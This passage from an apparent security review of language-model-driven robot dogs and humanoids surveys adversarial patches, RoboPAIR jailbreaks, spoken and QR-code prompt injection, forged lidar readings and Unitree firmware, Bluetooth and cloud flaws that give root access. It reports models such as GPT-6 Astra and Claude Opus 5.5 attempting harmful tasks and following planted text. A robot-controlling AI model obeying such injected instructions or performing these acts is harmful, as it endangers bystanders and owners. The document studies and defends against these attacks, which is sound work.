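The researchers then found that the transferable patches all disturbed how the model perceived the robot itself. Some made the model's internal signals for "robot arm" appear where the patch was, creating a "phantom robot". The patch in *VLA-Hijack* (2026) instead suppressed those signals where the real arm was. One patch probably works across many tasks because it disturbs how the model perceives the arm, which is always present even when the objects change.

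A patch cannot change where the arm really is, and sensors in the joints measure that without using the camera. The defence combines the joint angles with the arm's known shape and the camera's known position to calculate where the arm should appear in the picture. It then examines the model's internal signals to find where the model perceives an arm, and measures the mismatch:

D = √( Σₖ πₖ dₖ² ).

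The model divides the picture into small squares, numbered by k. πₖ is the share of the arm-like signal in square k, and dₖ is the distance from that square to the nearest one where the arm should be. If all the signal lies on the real arm, D is zero. If a patch draws half of it to a spot eight squares away, D is √(0.5 × 64), or about 5.7.

When D exceeds a set limit, the program finds the squares that contribute most to the mismatch. It leaves out those where the real arm should be and hides the rest from the model one at a time until D falls. This requires no retraining of the model and no examples of attacks.

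In the real-world test, a robot arm had to put a yellow duck in a blue bowl. The patch came from an early attack described in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024).

| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No patch | 19 of 20 |
| Patch, no defence | 5 of 20 |
| Patch, with defence | 16 of 20 |

The defence detected the patch in all 20 trials. With samples this small, 16 is not clearly worse than 19, but the difference between 5 and 16 is too large to plausibly be chance. The trials covered only one task and one kind of patch. In simulation, the defence detected 98% of attacked pictures with OpenVLA and 94% with π0. It wrongly flagged 1.7% and 0.9% of clean ones, so a robot taking a picture every second could raise a false alarm every minute or two. These false alarms seem to do little harm, because the defence hides only part of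 the picture, and success without an attack hardly changed.

Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence and designed their patches to keep D low. These patches either still triggered the alarm or became about as weak as random noise. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one basic attack on one model and one set of tasks.

The defence assumes that the joint readings have not been tampered with. Someone who has broken into the robot's software could falsify them to match what the patch makes the model perceive. The camera must also stay where it was when the owner calibrated it. A turn of only three degrees often raised the mismatch noticeably, so a knock to the camera can look like an attack.

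A patch can mislead the model about an object without affecting how it perceives the arm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their defence would miss such a patch, which may be the defence's most important limitation. They did not test it against the two redirection attacks described above, in which the robot picks up the wrong object.

### Patches compared with written signs

Written signs are easier to make than patches, because an attacker can write a plausible notice without ever having used the robot's model, while making the strongest patches requires a full copy of it. Burbano and colleagues, who designed the CHAI signs, found patches harder to use in their settings.

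| | Written sign | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | Often only a guess at the robot's job | Usually a copy of the model, or many trials with it |
| Effect on other models | The same words can work on several | Disruption sometimes carries over, redirection rarely |
| What bystanders notice | A message they can read and question | A pattern with no obvious purpose |
| Main physical limit | The camera must be able to read the letters | The pattern must fill enough of the picture |

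Patches are useful to an attacker because people cannot tell what they are for. A worker who reads a notice sending the patrol dog away may take it down, but a colourful print could pass for decoration. Huang and colleagues also made a version of their tablecloth that resembled an ordinary picture. It made the arm pick up the knife in 17 of 50 trials, compared with 19 for the undisguised version.

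### What might happen on a walking robot

A robot arm's camera usually sees the same table from a similar distance, while a robot dog's view changes with every step. The survey *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (2025) notes that changing viewpoints and complex surroundings limited early attacks on robots that navigate in real settings.

Size is another obstacle. The patches in Ye and colleagues' simulations covered 3.5% to 4.7% of the picture. If a dog's camera has a horizontal view of 100 degrees and takes widescreen pictures, a square poster three metres away would have to be about a metre wide to fill 3.5% of the picture. A sheet of A4 paper would have to be within about 75 cm of the camera. Smaller patches might work on some models, but a sheet large enough for a robot working at a table may be far too small in a warehouse.

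Two studies, both in simulation, are partial exceptions to the focus on arms. In one, Chen and colleagues put their patches on objects that a simulated robot had to find, and its average success rate fell from 95% to 72%. The drop ranged from 40 percentage points for the television to none for a bed. The paper describes 100 runs per object, which cannot produce percentages such as 78.57%, so the samples were probably smaller and the figures for single objects are rough.

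*AdvNav* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on MapGPT, a navigation program that uses a general-purpose language model to choose each move. Adding noise to the camera pictures made MapGPT fail on 87% of the routes it could otherwise complete when it used GPT-4V, an old OpenAI model, and on 66% when it used Qwen3-VL. This is the closest match to a language model driving a robot dog. But the noise covered every picture completely, like fog or dust on the lens, which a poster on a wall can't do. The attackers also needed to see the probability the model assigned to each possible move, which many commercial models don't provide.

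If a patch misled the driving model, the dog could walk the wrong way without falling, because its locomotion controller would still keep it upright. Sabouri rates four-legged robots' tolerance of corrupted sensor data as very low, with less than 50 milliseconds before they become unstable, but this must depend on which sensor is corrupted. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a Go2 use a depth camera to cross gaps and platforms. When they blocked the camera or changed the light sharply, the robot switched to sensing its own body and kept walking.

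Without such a fallback, bad pictures can cause falls. In *REDACT*, Kirdwichai, Driskell-Poole and colleagues (2026) tested walking software for a simulated Go2 on depth pictures with kinds of damage absent from its training. Under the worst damage, existing designs finished the course 37% of the time on average, while one that ignored inconsistent parts of the picture finished it 74% of the time. The damage was random rather than an attack, and a flat printed pattern may not change a depth picture much.

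The joint-sensor defence would also need changes for a robot dog. An arm is usually in its own camera's view, but a Go2's front camera probably shows little of the robot's body, which leaves almost nothing to compare with the joint readings. The defence might instead check the shift in the camera's view against the distance the legs have walked, but Wang and colleagues tested the defence only on arms.

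## Spoken commands, typed commands and false range readings

An attacker can influence a robot's driving model by speaking or typing to the robot, or by replacing its lidar readings with false ones, without putting anything in front of its camera. Researchers jailbroke a Go2 by voice in 2024. In a simulated test from 2026, forged lidar readings determined the robot's next move in all 90 runs, although anyone able to forge them could also have commanded the motors directly.

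### RoboPAIR

In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues introduced RoboPAIR, a program that rewords a harmful request until a robot's model complies. They tested it on three systems, including a Go2 running GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old. They call the Go2 result the first successful jailbreak of a commercial robot in use.

RoboPAIR builds on PAIR, an earlier program for jailbreaking chatbots. In PAIR, one language model writes a request and sends it to the target model. Another model, the judge, scores the reply from 1 (harmless) to 10 (a full jailbreak), and the first model uses the score to write a better request.

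PAIR worked poorly on robots. It tended to ask for information, such as a tutorial, when the researchers needed commands that a robot could carry out. When it did get commands, they often called functions that the robot did not have or ignored obstacles around it. Robey and colleagues therefore gave the request-writing model a list of the robot's functions and examples of harmful actions. They also added a syntax checker, a further model that scores from 1 to 10 whether the robot could run the reply. The search ends when

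J ≥ t_J and S ≥ t_S,

where J is the judge's score, S is the syntax checker's score, and t_J and t_S are thresholds that the researchers set. It gives up after ten rounds. The syntax checker tests only whether the robot has the functions, so a reply can pass even if running it would do no damage in that particular room.

The requests are in ordinary language, unlike some chatbot attacks that rely on meaningless strings of characters. A person can therefore say them aloud to a robot that only takes spoken orders.

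| Target | Driving model | What the attacker could reach |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's self-driving model | Dolphins | Everything, including the model's internal numbers |
| Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics | GPT-4o | Part of the system |
| Unitree Go2 | GPT-3.5 | Only spoken requests and the replies |

The self-driving tests used seven short video clips. For each clip, the researchers tried to make the model plan a dangerous manoeuvre, such as driving into pedestrians on a crossing. These tests measured the model's plans rather than actual driving. The harmful tasks for the robots included colliding with people, spying on them and delivering a bomb.

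The models refused when the researchers asked directly, but RoboPAIR often achieved a 100% success rate. Simpler methods, such as using a fixed template or asking again with fewer details, gave similar results, so RoboPAIR's elaborate search was not always necessary and the models' refusals must have been easy to get around.

Dorzhiev notes that the perfect scores come from samples of five, and five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 48%. The search could also try up to ten requests. If each independently had a 30% chance of working, at least one would work 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰), so a success rate near 100% doesn't mean that nearly every request worked.

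Like Unitree, Boston Dynamics has connected a chatbot to its robot dog. Spot gained ChatGPT and voice control in 2023, according to *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog*. George Pappas, one of the RoboPAIR researchers, says in the University of Pennsylvania's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that different communities had traditionally studied jailbreaking and robot control. That may explain why the problem got little attention earlier. The RoboPAIR team sent its findings to NVIDIA, Clearpath and Unitree before publishing them, but none of the three replied to requests for comment.

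### Refusing depends on seeing the danger

Two years later, a fictional setting could still get a robot's model to comply. In the June 2026 Oxford Martin School article, the researcher Fazl Barez describes tests in which AI-controlled robots readily refused direct orders to hurt someone but complied when he and his colleagues presented the order as film dialogue. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as the best places to leave an explosive. The article doesn't name the models or give success rates, so the trick may have worked mainly on older models.

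Barez also gives a reason why training a robot's model to refuse is harder than training a chatbot to do so. A chatbot should never give out a recipe for a bomb, but tipping a kettle is the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. The wording of an order may therefore be harmless, and the model has to recognise the danger from the robot's surroundings.

Current models often fail to do this. *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes an experiment called RoboSpoof. Researchers had five models control a real robot with two arms and three cameras: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. They asked for five things that a robot should refuse to do, such as stabbing an object that was really a baby doll, or making someone a drink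 from a bottle labelled as bleach. They changed only the pictures, not the requests.

| Camera pictures | Trials in which the model attempted the task |
|---|---|
| Clear | 81 of 300 (27%) |
| Blurred | 263 of 300 (88%) |
| Altered to look harmless | 291 of 300 (97%) |

The last row is the least surprising, because the researchers replaced the doll with an apple in the pictures, and a robot has no obvious reason to refuse to cut an apple. An attacker would also need control of the video to make this swap.

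The blurred pictures are more worrying, because dirt on the lens or poor light could have a similar effect. The models could have stopped and reported that they couldn't see properly. Gemini 4 Argon attempted the harmful task in 45% of the blurred trials, while the other four did so in 97% to 100%. With altered pictures, Gemini attempted it in 85% of trials. If each model had an equal share of the trials, the other four never refused the task when the picture was altered.

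These figures count attempts. The bottles were empty, a separate model scored the behaviour, and nobody checked where the objects ended up. Even so, the 27% rate with clear pictures shows that an attacker can sometimes prompt an attempt with a plain request, without a jailbreak or a bad camera.

*LEASH* (2026) also found that current models can do harm without a jailbreak. In 13 tasks with a real robot arm, GPT-6 Astra caused harm or danger in two, Claude Opus 5.5 in three, GPT-6.1 Sol in five and Grok 4.7 in ten. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water. Some of the difference between models reflects how well they control an arm. Grok 4.7, for example, hit its own camera, according to Antipov (2026) in *Claude топит смартфоны, Gemini машет ножом. Будущее робототехники выглядит всё страшнее*.

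### The Black Hat demonstration

In August 2026, a team called BT6 presented "kinetic prompt injection", meaning prompt injection that makes a machine move, at the security conference Black Hat USA. According to the headline of Antipov (2026), *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, a Unitree robot dog attacked a person after people merely talked to it, but the article itself supports a weaker claim.

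BT6 used a Go2 with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0, two Google models made for robots. The attacks reached the models only through the dog's standard camera and microphone. The team did not need to steal a password or change the robot's software.

In the spoken test, people said phrases near the robot. The microphone passed these to the model with all the other sound it picked up, and the system could then choose more aggressive behaviour. BT6 compared what the dog did before, during and after the speech. The order to target a person came from a separate test, in which a QR code contained instructions to find someone by the colour of their shoes, run up to them and jump. Antipov writes that the robot's behaviour changed noticeably after it read the code, but does not describe it hitting anyone. The headline seems to have merged the two tests.

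The article also leaves out which of the two models ran in each test, the exact words people spoke, how often the attacks worked and which tests the audience watched live. The demonstration is therefore reasonable evidence that speech and images can change what a Go2 does, but it doesn't show how reliably they do so.

It is also a rare report of camera prompt injection on a robot dog. People can't read a QR code by eye, so a passing worker would have no more reason to take one down than to take down an adversarial patch, and a QR code is far easier to make. The attack only works if something decodes the QR code. If a separate program did this for BT6's dog, an owner could block that route by removing the program, but there would be no such easy fix if the model read the code itself.

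BT6 describes three kinds of failure. The robot may move against its task or its safety rules, it may start taking orders from the attacker instead of its operator, or it may ignore, delay or reinterpret later orders because of what it heard earlier. The last could be especially dangerous, since someone who sees the dog misbehaving will probably shout at it to stop. If an earlier instruction has made the model ignore such shouts, the person needs a way to stop the robot that doesn't go through the model.

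The team also examined the Go2's software and reported a built-in skill whose name refers to attacking people and a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. Antipov doesn't report that the model used either one in the tests. But a model that chooses from a list of skills can only do what is on the list, so owners should know what their robot's list contains.

Speech and pictures can affect more than a robot's movement. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao used prompt injection against the AI agent in Unitree's robots to gain root access.

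GPT-6.1 Sol, which is much more recent than the models in most experiments with signs, has also followed text in a simulated robot's view. Antipov reports that in one of the tests accompanying *LEASH*, it obeyed writing on a tablet and picked up a knife instead of the ketchup its user had asked for, though this is a single example.

### Typed and spoken orders in RIPA

Dorzhiev's RIPA experiments from June 2026 tested attacks through speech and lidar as well as through text in the camera's view, all on the same simulated wheeled robot. In the text and speech tests, an attack counted as successful if the robot drove to the wrong zone.

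The text tests used three hostile wordings, each run 100 times per model. One was a plain order to change destination, one posed as a system message, and one imitated the hidden markers that separate the parts of a chat.

| Model | Parameters | Plain order | False system message | Imitated markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n | About 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
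| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | About 284 billion | 99% | 93% | 61% |

Without an attack, every model sent the robot to the correct zone. Dorzhiev suggests that Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 learned in training to treat the typical vocabulary of an attack as suspicious, but not its structure. This explanation is plausible, but he did not test it.

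The 61% attack success rate for DeepSeek is partly due to slow replies. In 15 of the 100 runs, the model took longer than eight seconds to reply, and Dorzhiev counted those as failed attacks. In the other 85 runs, the attack succeeded about 72% of the time.

That result also shows how small samples can mislead. With five runs, the attack had appeared to work every time. If the true rate were 61% and the runs were independent, five successes in five runs would happen about 8% of the time. Dorzhiev recommends at least 100 runs, which is sensible for a model whose answers vary. For the other four, 100 different wordings would probably have been more informative.

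The camera part of the experiment was limited. Dorzhiev generated five images containing text, blurred one of them, and ran all five through a text-reading program, which preserved the wording in each. He used clean digital images rather than a moving camera filming a sign on a wall. The experiment shows what can happen once the robot has read the words, but not how often it would read them.

For the spoken attack, Dorzhiev had a program read each wording aloud and transcribed the recording with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition software. Dorzhiev then gave the transcript to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 30 runs per wording.

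| Wording | Words that Whisper got wrong | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain order | 17% | 30 of 30 |
| False system message | 40% | 30 of 30 |
| Imitated markers | 92% | 29 of 30 |

The single failure was another slow answer. Whisper's transcription lost almost all of the imitated markers, but the order was still understandable, and the model followed it more often than the typed version. The markers may have made the typed text look suspicious, in which case the bad transcription helped the attacker. The comparison between spoken and typed orders is uncertain because of different sample sizes and slow answers.

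The spoken test left out the microphone, the room and background noise. Dorzhiev also transcribed each recording only once and used the same transcript in all 30 runs. The results show that a model may follow words that speech recognition has mangled, but the test did not measure whether a robot dog walking through a noisy warehouse would pick up those words.

A robot that takes spoken orders also has to decide whose orders to follow. A transcript contains the words but not the voice, so the model can't tell whether the intruder or the night manager spoke unless another program identifies the speaker. BT6's spoken test on the Go2 exploited a similar weakness.

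### What one model per size can show

Larger models in RIPA were not consistently more resistant, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama obeyed every hostile wording. This shows that large models are not always safe, but RIPA cannot show whether size helps in general, because the five models came from four organisations that trained them on different data and in different ways. If the Llama obeyed because of how Meta trained it, a model of the same size from another company might have refused. A fairer test would compare several sizes of one model family, trained in the same way, and repeat this for several families.

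The two Llama models come closest to such a comparison, and the larger one did worse on the plain order. But they are different versions, Llama 3 and Llama 3.3, so training could explain the difference as easily as size.

The size of a model can be ambiguous. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has about 284 billion parameters in total but uses only an estimated 13 billion for each piece of text. It is the largest of the five models by total parameters but close to the middle by the number it uses at a time.

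Dorzhiev acknowledges most of these limits and calls his finding an existence result. But he also writes that vulnerability does not diminish with scale, which tests of five models cannot establish. None of the models he tested was a leading one in 2026, and he ran them without the extra filters a commercial provider might use.

### Forged lidar readings

The lidar attack contains no hidden order. In Dorzhiev's system, a lidar scan consists of 360 distances measured in a circle around the robot. A program divides them into eight sectors and finds the nearest object in each:

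dₖ = the smallest rᵢ among the readings i in sector k,

where rᵢ is a single distance and dₖ is the result for sector k. The program then describes each sector in words, for example as clear or close. It places this description in the system prompt, the part of the model's input that normally holds the developer's standing instructions. The model replies with "move forward", "turn left" or "stop".

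Using the smallest distance is a sensible precaution, because a thin table leg may appear in only one or two readings. But if the sectors are equal, each has 45 readings, and a single false one could make the whole sector look blocked.

Dorzhiev wrote a program that published forged scans ten times a second over the robot's messaging network, overriding the real ones. He set false obstacles at 0.3 metres and open space at 3.5 metres, and ran each attack 30 times with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

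| Forged scan | What the robot did | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle only in front | Turned left | 30 of 30 |
| Obstacles in every direction | Stopped | 30 of 30 |
| Obstacles everywhere except in front | Stopped | 30 of 30 |

When the scan showed open space all round, the robot moved forward.

When a model acts on false range readings, its reasoning is mostly sound. A robot that detects a wall 30 cm ahead should turn, and one with obstacles on every side should stop. This differs from attacks that use a notice or a spoken order, where the model mistakenly treats a stranger's words as instructions. Training the model to ignore strangers' instructions would not help against false readings, because they contain no instructions. Dorzhiev's text filter wouldn't catch the attack either, since it checks only the text and speech channels.

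The scan with a clear path ahead is harder to interpret. Dorzhiev argues that the model stops once enough sectors look blocked, even if it could still move forward. But he tested only scans with one, seven and eight blocked sectors, so the threshold is unknown. Stopping may also be reasonable for a robot that seems almost surrounded.

The 100% success rate is less alarming than it sounds, because the first two scans would have fooled any model that used its sensors properly almost every time. A model that ignored its sensors would have resisted the attack but driven into real walls. Dorzhiev expected the result and says it measures the absence of any check on whether the readings make sense. The set-up as described gave the model no camera picture to compare with the lidar. A more revealing test would combine a forged scan with a clear picture of an empty corridor and see which one the model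 followed.

Dorzhiev also points out that anyone who can publish false scans on an unprotected network can take direct control of the robot by publishing motion commands, which is much simpler. Turning on authentication, so that programs accept messages only from approved senders, would prevent both attacks.

He argues that forging the scans is still useful because it is harder to detect. Some owners may use a guard program that lets a command through only if the model issued it. A forged scan gets past this guard because the model itself issues the command. The logs would then show that the robot stopped for an obstacle, and people might not suspect an attack. In the warehouse, the intruder could hold the patrol dog in one aisle while it appeared to be behaving cautiously.

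Dorzhiev did not interfere with a physical lidar or use live readings from the simulated one. His attack requires access to the robot's network or one of its programs. An intruder without that access could put a cardboard box in front of the robot. The lidar readings would be accurate, but a robot that always turns left at an obstacle would still go where the intruder wanted.

Many robot-dog systems are less exposed to forged text descriptions because ordinary software handles the distances. But Berman and colleagues' tests showed that developers have good reason to put sensor readings into the prompt, such as a line of text giving the robot's heading. A false heading would enter the prompt the same way, and a model that relied on it could reason correctly and still send the robot down the wrong corridor.

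## Security flaws in the robots' radios, networks and software

Forging a robot's lidar readings requires access to its network or software, and researchers have repeatedly shown how a stranger can get it. Between September 2025 and October 2026, they published flaws in Unitree's Bluetooth set-up, radio controller, local network, phone app, cloud service and firmware updates. Several gave attackers root access. Unitree has fixed some of the flaws, but nobody outside the company has confirmed most of the fixes. One flaw will probably stay open on the EDU version of the Go2, the version people buy to connect a language model.

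| Way in | Who can use it | What the designers relied on | Fixed by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth set-up | Anyone in Bluetooth range | Encryption keys that every robot shared | Unitree announced fixes in 2025 |
| Radio controller | Anyone in radio range | A short number | Not on existing robots |
| Local network | Anyone on the same network | Everyone on the network being friendly | Probably not on the Go2 EDU |
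| Phone app | Someone with the owner's phone, or the author of a shared program | The app's stored programs being genuine | Unitree says so |
| Cloud service | Anyone with a Unitree account | Users asking only about their own robots | Yes, for the 2026 flaw |
| Firmware updates | Someone who can get an altered update onto the robot | Encryption whose key outsiders can recover | No fix listed |

### Bluetooth set-up

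The owner connects a new robot to the home Wi-Fi by sending it the network's name and password from a phone over Bluetooth. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, an attack on this setup process that worked on Unitree's Go2 and B2 dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like a Bad One* (2025) describes it as one of the first public attacks to work across a robot maker's whole product line.

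The designers relied on encryption to keep strangers out, but every robot had the same keys, so anyone who extracted them from one robot could use them on all the others. The robots also passed the Wi-Fi name and password to their operating system without checking them, so an attacker could send a command in place of a password and the robot would run it with root access.

Programmers call this command injection. It resembles prompt injection, because in both cases a computer treats data as instructions. But a programmer can fix command injection completely by passing the text in a way that stops the operating system from executing it. Nobody has found an equally reliable fix for prompt injection.

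One flaw affected many machines because they share software. According to NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, all Unitree models run firmware (the robot's built-in software) from a single codebase, with separate branches for the G1 and Go2.

Makris's public demonstration only restarted the robot. He told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could also install a hidden program that sends out data and blocks new firmware, so the robot would stay infected even after Unitree released a fix. He tried to warn the Nottinghamshire police, who were testing a Go2, but said they ignored him.

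Unitree announced on 29 September 2025 that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. However, *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) reports that Benn Jordan, testing a Unitree robot dog for a video, could still easily run commands on it through the Wi-Fi password field. Posch doesn't give the robot's firmware version, so the robot may not have been updated, or the fix may have been incomplete.

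In August 2026 Olivier Laflamme published another Bluetooth attack, on the G1 EDU humanoid. By then each of these robots had its own key, and only Unitree's cloud service was supposed to be able to unlock it. A mistake in that service let Laflamme get the key to a stranger's robot. The rest of the attack used a buffer overflow in the Wi-Fi set-up software. A buffer overflow happens when a program copies incoming data into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the length, and the excess overwrites whatever is stored next to it. The attack again gave root access, on the computer that controls the robot's movement.

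### The radio controller

In December 2025, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao presented several attacks on Unitree robots at the Chaos Communication Congress, a yearly hackers' conference in Germany. One used the hand-held radio controller. According to heise's *39C3*, a German news report on the talk, the link between the controller and the robot was unencrypted. A two-byte number was the main thing tying a controller to its robot, and it has only 65,536 possible values, so an attacker can try them all.

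In a recorded demonstration, the researchers steered a G1 without having touched it or learned its pairing password. This attack lets someone drive the robot but does not by itself give access to its files. It may be the hardest of these flaws to deal with, because Unitree said it could fix the problem only in its next generation of hardware, so robots already sold will keep the weakness. heise, which describes the test, doesn't say whether a Go2's controller has the same flaw.

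### The local network

The programs inside a Unitree robot exchange messages through DDS, which verifies senders only if its security checks are switched on. Unitree's designers instead assumed that every device on the network could be trusted.

*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes a flaw (CVE-2026-27509) that Laflamme and a colleague called Ruikai found within two days of their Go2's arrival. Someone on the same network could send the robot a program, which the robot saved and linked to a button on the hand-held controller. The program ran with root access the next time anyone pressed that button, possibly days after the intruder had left. The link survived a restart.

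The flaw affected firmware versions 1.1.7 to 1.1.9, and version 1.1.11 on the EDU. On the cheaper models, version 1.1.11 hid the messaging channels that the attack needed. Laflamme expects that Unitree will not close the hole on the EDU, because customers buy that model to send it commands from their own programs. Checking the sender would close the hole and still let customers do this, but each owner would have to set up trusted programs. For now, an EDU on an office network may accept commands from anyone else on that network.

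*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) reports that the G1's internal messages are unencrypted and include sound, camera pictures and lidar data. An intruder on the local network could read these messages and use them to plan an attack on the driving model, for example by checking how a notice looks from the robot's height.

A more recent Go2 flaw, CVE-2026-115995, is another command injection and entered the public catalogue on 24 October 2026. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) reproduces the entry, which lists versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4 as affected. According to the entry, an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network without logging in, but only if a user unwittingly helps by doing something ordinary. Nobody had reported an attack by that date.

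It is unclear whether Unitree has fixed this flaw. The page's field for the fixed version is empty, but AI-generated advice on the same page recommends 1.1.11.5 as the official fix. That advice may be right, but owners should check it with Unitree. Robots running the later version 1.1.13 fall outside the listed range of affected versions, but they may still be vulnerable.

The catalogue rates CVE-2026-115995 at 9.4 out of 10, but such scores are a rough guide to the danger from a robot. They measure what an attacker can do to a computer, and leave out how many robots share the flaw and how much a robot weighs. UniPwn scored only 7.3 in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, although it worked on two kinds of dog and two kinds of humanoid. A flaw in the G1 EDU's chat feature scored 8.8 on the same scale.

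### The phone app

The Go2's phone app lets people build simple programs by joining blocks on the screen, then run them from a controller button. The app stores these programs on the phone, and the designers assumed that anything stored there was harmless. Laflamme and Ruikai changed a stored program to include their own commands, and the robot ran it with root access.

They found this flaw, CVE-2026-27510, on the same day they learned that version 1.1.11 blocked their network attack. The new version blocked that route without fixing the underlying flaw, so the robot still ran any program that reached it. When a flaw is hidden this way, attackers often just look for another route.

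An intruder needs the owner's unlocked phone to change a stored program, so that form of the attack is fairly unlikely. The app's marketplace, where owners share programs, is a bigger risk. According to vuln.today's *CVE-2026-27510*, a malicious program from the marketplace could run its author's commands on every robot whose owner imported and used it. The attacker would not need the owner's phone or a radio, and could be in another country.

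Unitree released a fix in version 1.1.13 on 24 February 2026 and introduced strict checks on programs that people upload to the marketplace. Laflamme had not retested the flaw when he published his account three days later.

### The cloud service

A cloud service can put many robots at risk at once, because an attacker doesn't have to be near any of them. Qu and colleagues used a flaw in Unitree's service to take over G1 robots through the internet. They could then watch the camera feed, use the speaker and run commands as root. According to heise, the password for remote access was often easy to work out from the robot's serial number, which isn't secret.

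The scale of this attack is uncertain. In one place, the summary of the talk describes the target as any internet-connected G1, and in another as any internet-connected Unitree robot. heise repeats the researchers' figure of more than 50,000 G1s sold. Unitree's prospectus gives total sales of 5,632 humanoids of all kinds from 2023 to 2025, so the real number of G1s was probably about a tenth of the researchers' figure or less.

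Laflamme's August 2026 attack depended on a different mistake in Unitree's cloud service. When someone asked the service to unlock a robot's key, it checked that the person had logged in (authentication) but not that they owned the robot (authorisation). Anyone can open a Unitree account for free.

Unitree added the missing check in July 2026, before Laflamme published. The fix is on the company's side, so it applied to every robot immediately. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), an attacker following the published route now needs an account linked to the target robot, or the robot's key from another source. Anyone who collected keys before July might still be able to use them.

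The remaining flaws are in the robot's own firmware. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not confirm that any version fixed them. Modern Robotics reported in December that version 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not checked it.

### Firmware updates

Unitree relied on encryption to keep outsiders from altering its firmware updates. However, it distributes the encryption key in a form that outsiders can decrypt, according to the NVD entry for CVE-2026-1442. Someone could therefore decrypt an update, alter it and re-encrypt it, and the robot would accept it as genuine. In February 2026, the flaw appeared to affect every model Unitree was selling.

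The updates should have relied on a digital signature rather than encryption, whose purpose is to keep contents secret. The maker signs each update with a key that never leaves the company, and the robot needs only a public key to check the signature, so taking a robot apart reveals nothing that helps an attacker forge an update.

According to the same entry, there was no publicly known way to install an altered update on a robot without its owner noticing, so for most people this flaw is less urgent than the others. It matters more to someone who buys a used robot, since a previous owner could have installed altered firmware before selling it. It also matters more after a break-in, because an intruder might hide software in what looks like an official update.

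### From one robot to the next

Makris and Finisterre pointed out that UniPwn could spread without human help, because an infected robot could search for other Unitree robots in Bluetooth range and infect them. Laflamme tested this kind of spread in 2026 with two G1s in one room. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, notes that a test with two robots can't show how far an infection would travel.

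Whether it travels far depends on how many robots each infected one passes on to:

R = k × u × s.

Here k is the number of other robots that come within range of an infected one, u is the share of them without the fix, and s is the share of attempts that work. An infection grows when R is above 1 and dies out when R is below 1. Suppose an infected robot in a warehouse meets four others, half of them lack the fix, and the attack works 60% of the time. R is then 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2, so the infection grows. If the owner updates half of the robots that still lack the fix, R falls to 0.6.

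The two-robot test shows only that s is above zero. Since k is usually zero for a robot dog in a private house, an infection would be most likely to spread in laboratories, warehouses and shops that keep many robots together. In July 2026, the new ownership check in Unitree's cloud also stopped the particular method Laflamme used in his test from working.

### Where AI features and ordinary flaws meet

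The G1 has a voice assistant that uses an OpenAI language model to turn spoken requests into actions. At the Congress, Qu and colleagues showed that a prompt injection of a single spoken or typed sentence could make the assistant run commands on the robot's operating system with root access. UniPwn gained the same access through Bluetooth.

The model should not have followed the sentence, but the damage was possible because someone had connected the assistant to software that could run any command on the computer. If the assistant had been limited to a list of movements, the same sentence might have made the robot wave or walk, which can still be dangerous, but it could not have given access to the operating system. Better training would make the model less likely to follow such a sentence, and narrower permissions would limit the harm when it does.

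An AI feature can also create a flaw unrelated to the model's judgement. The G1 EDU's chat feature lets users upload documents as background for the assistant. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), the upload software did not properly check where it was saving a file. An attacker on the local network could put a file in a place that another program trusted, and that program would run it as root. The language model did not have to read the file. Laflamme reused this flaw to make his Bluetooth attack on the Wi-Fi set-up work reliably.

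Both cases suggest that adding a language model to a robot increases the risk even if the model itself cannot be tricked. The assistant needs a microphone service, an upload function, an internet connection and a way to start actions, and each adds new software that can contain ordinary bugs.

Root access also lets an intruder interfere with the model. Laflamme says he could have replaced a G1's onboard AI models, tampered with its perception and switched off its collision detection. On a robot dog driven by a language model, an intruder could replace the camera image before it reaches the model, or rewrite the owner's standing instructions.

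An intruder with root access can change every pixel of the robot's video, which makes some otherwise unrealistic attacks practical. The RoboSpoof attack required altering the video itself, and the noise that misled MapGPT covered the whole of every picture. Neither can be done with a poster on a wall.

If a remote server chooses the robot dog's moves, as in *Dual-Anchoring*, an intruder who breaks into the dog's computer can change the pictures it sends and the commands it carries out, but not instructions stored only on the server. If everything runs on the dog, the intruder can change the instructions too.

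As with forged lidar readings, though, deceiving the model mainly helps an intruder stay hidden. An intruder who only wants to walk the robot out of the building can command its legs directly.

### What the robots send to outside servers

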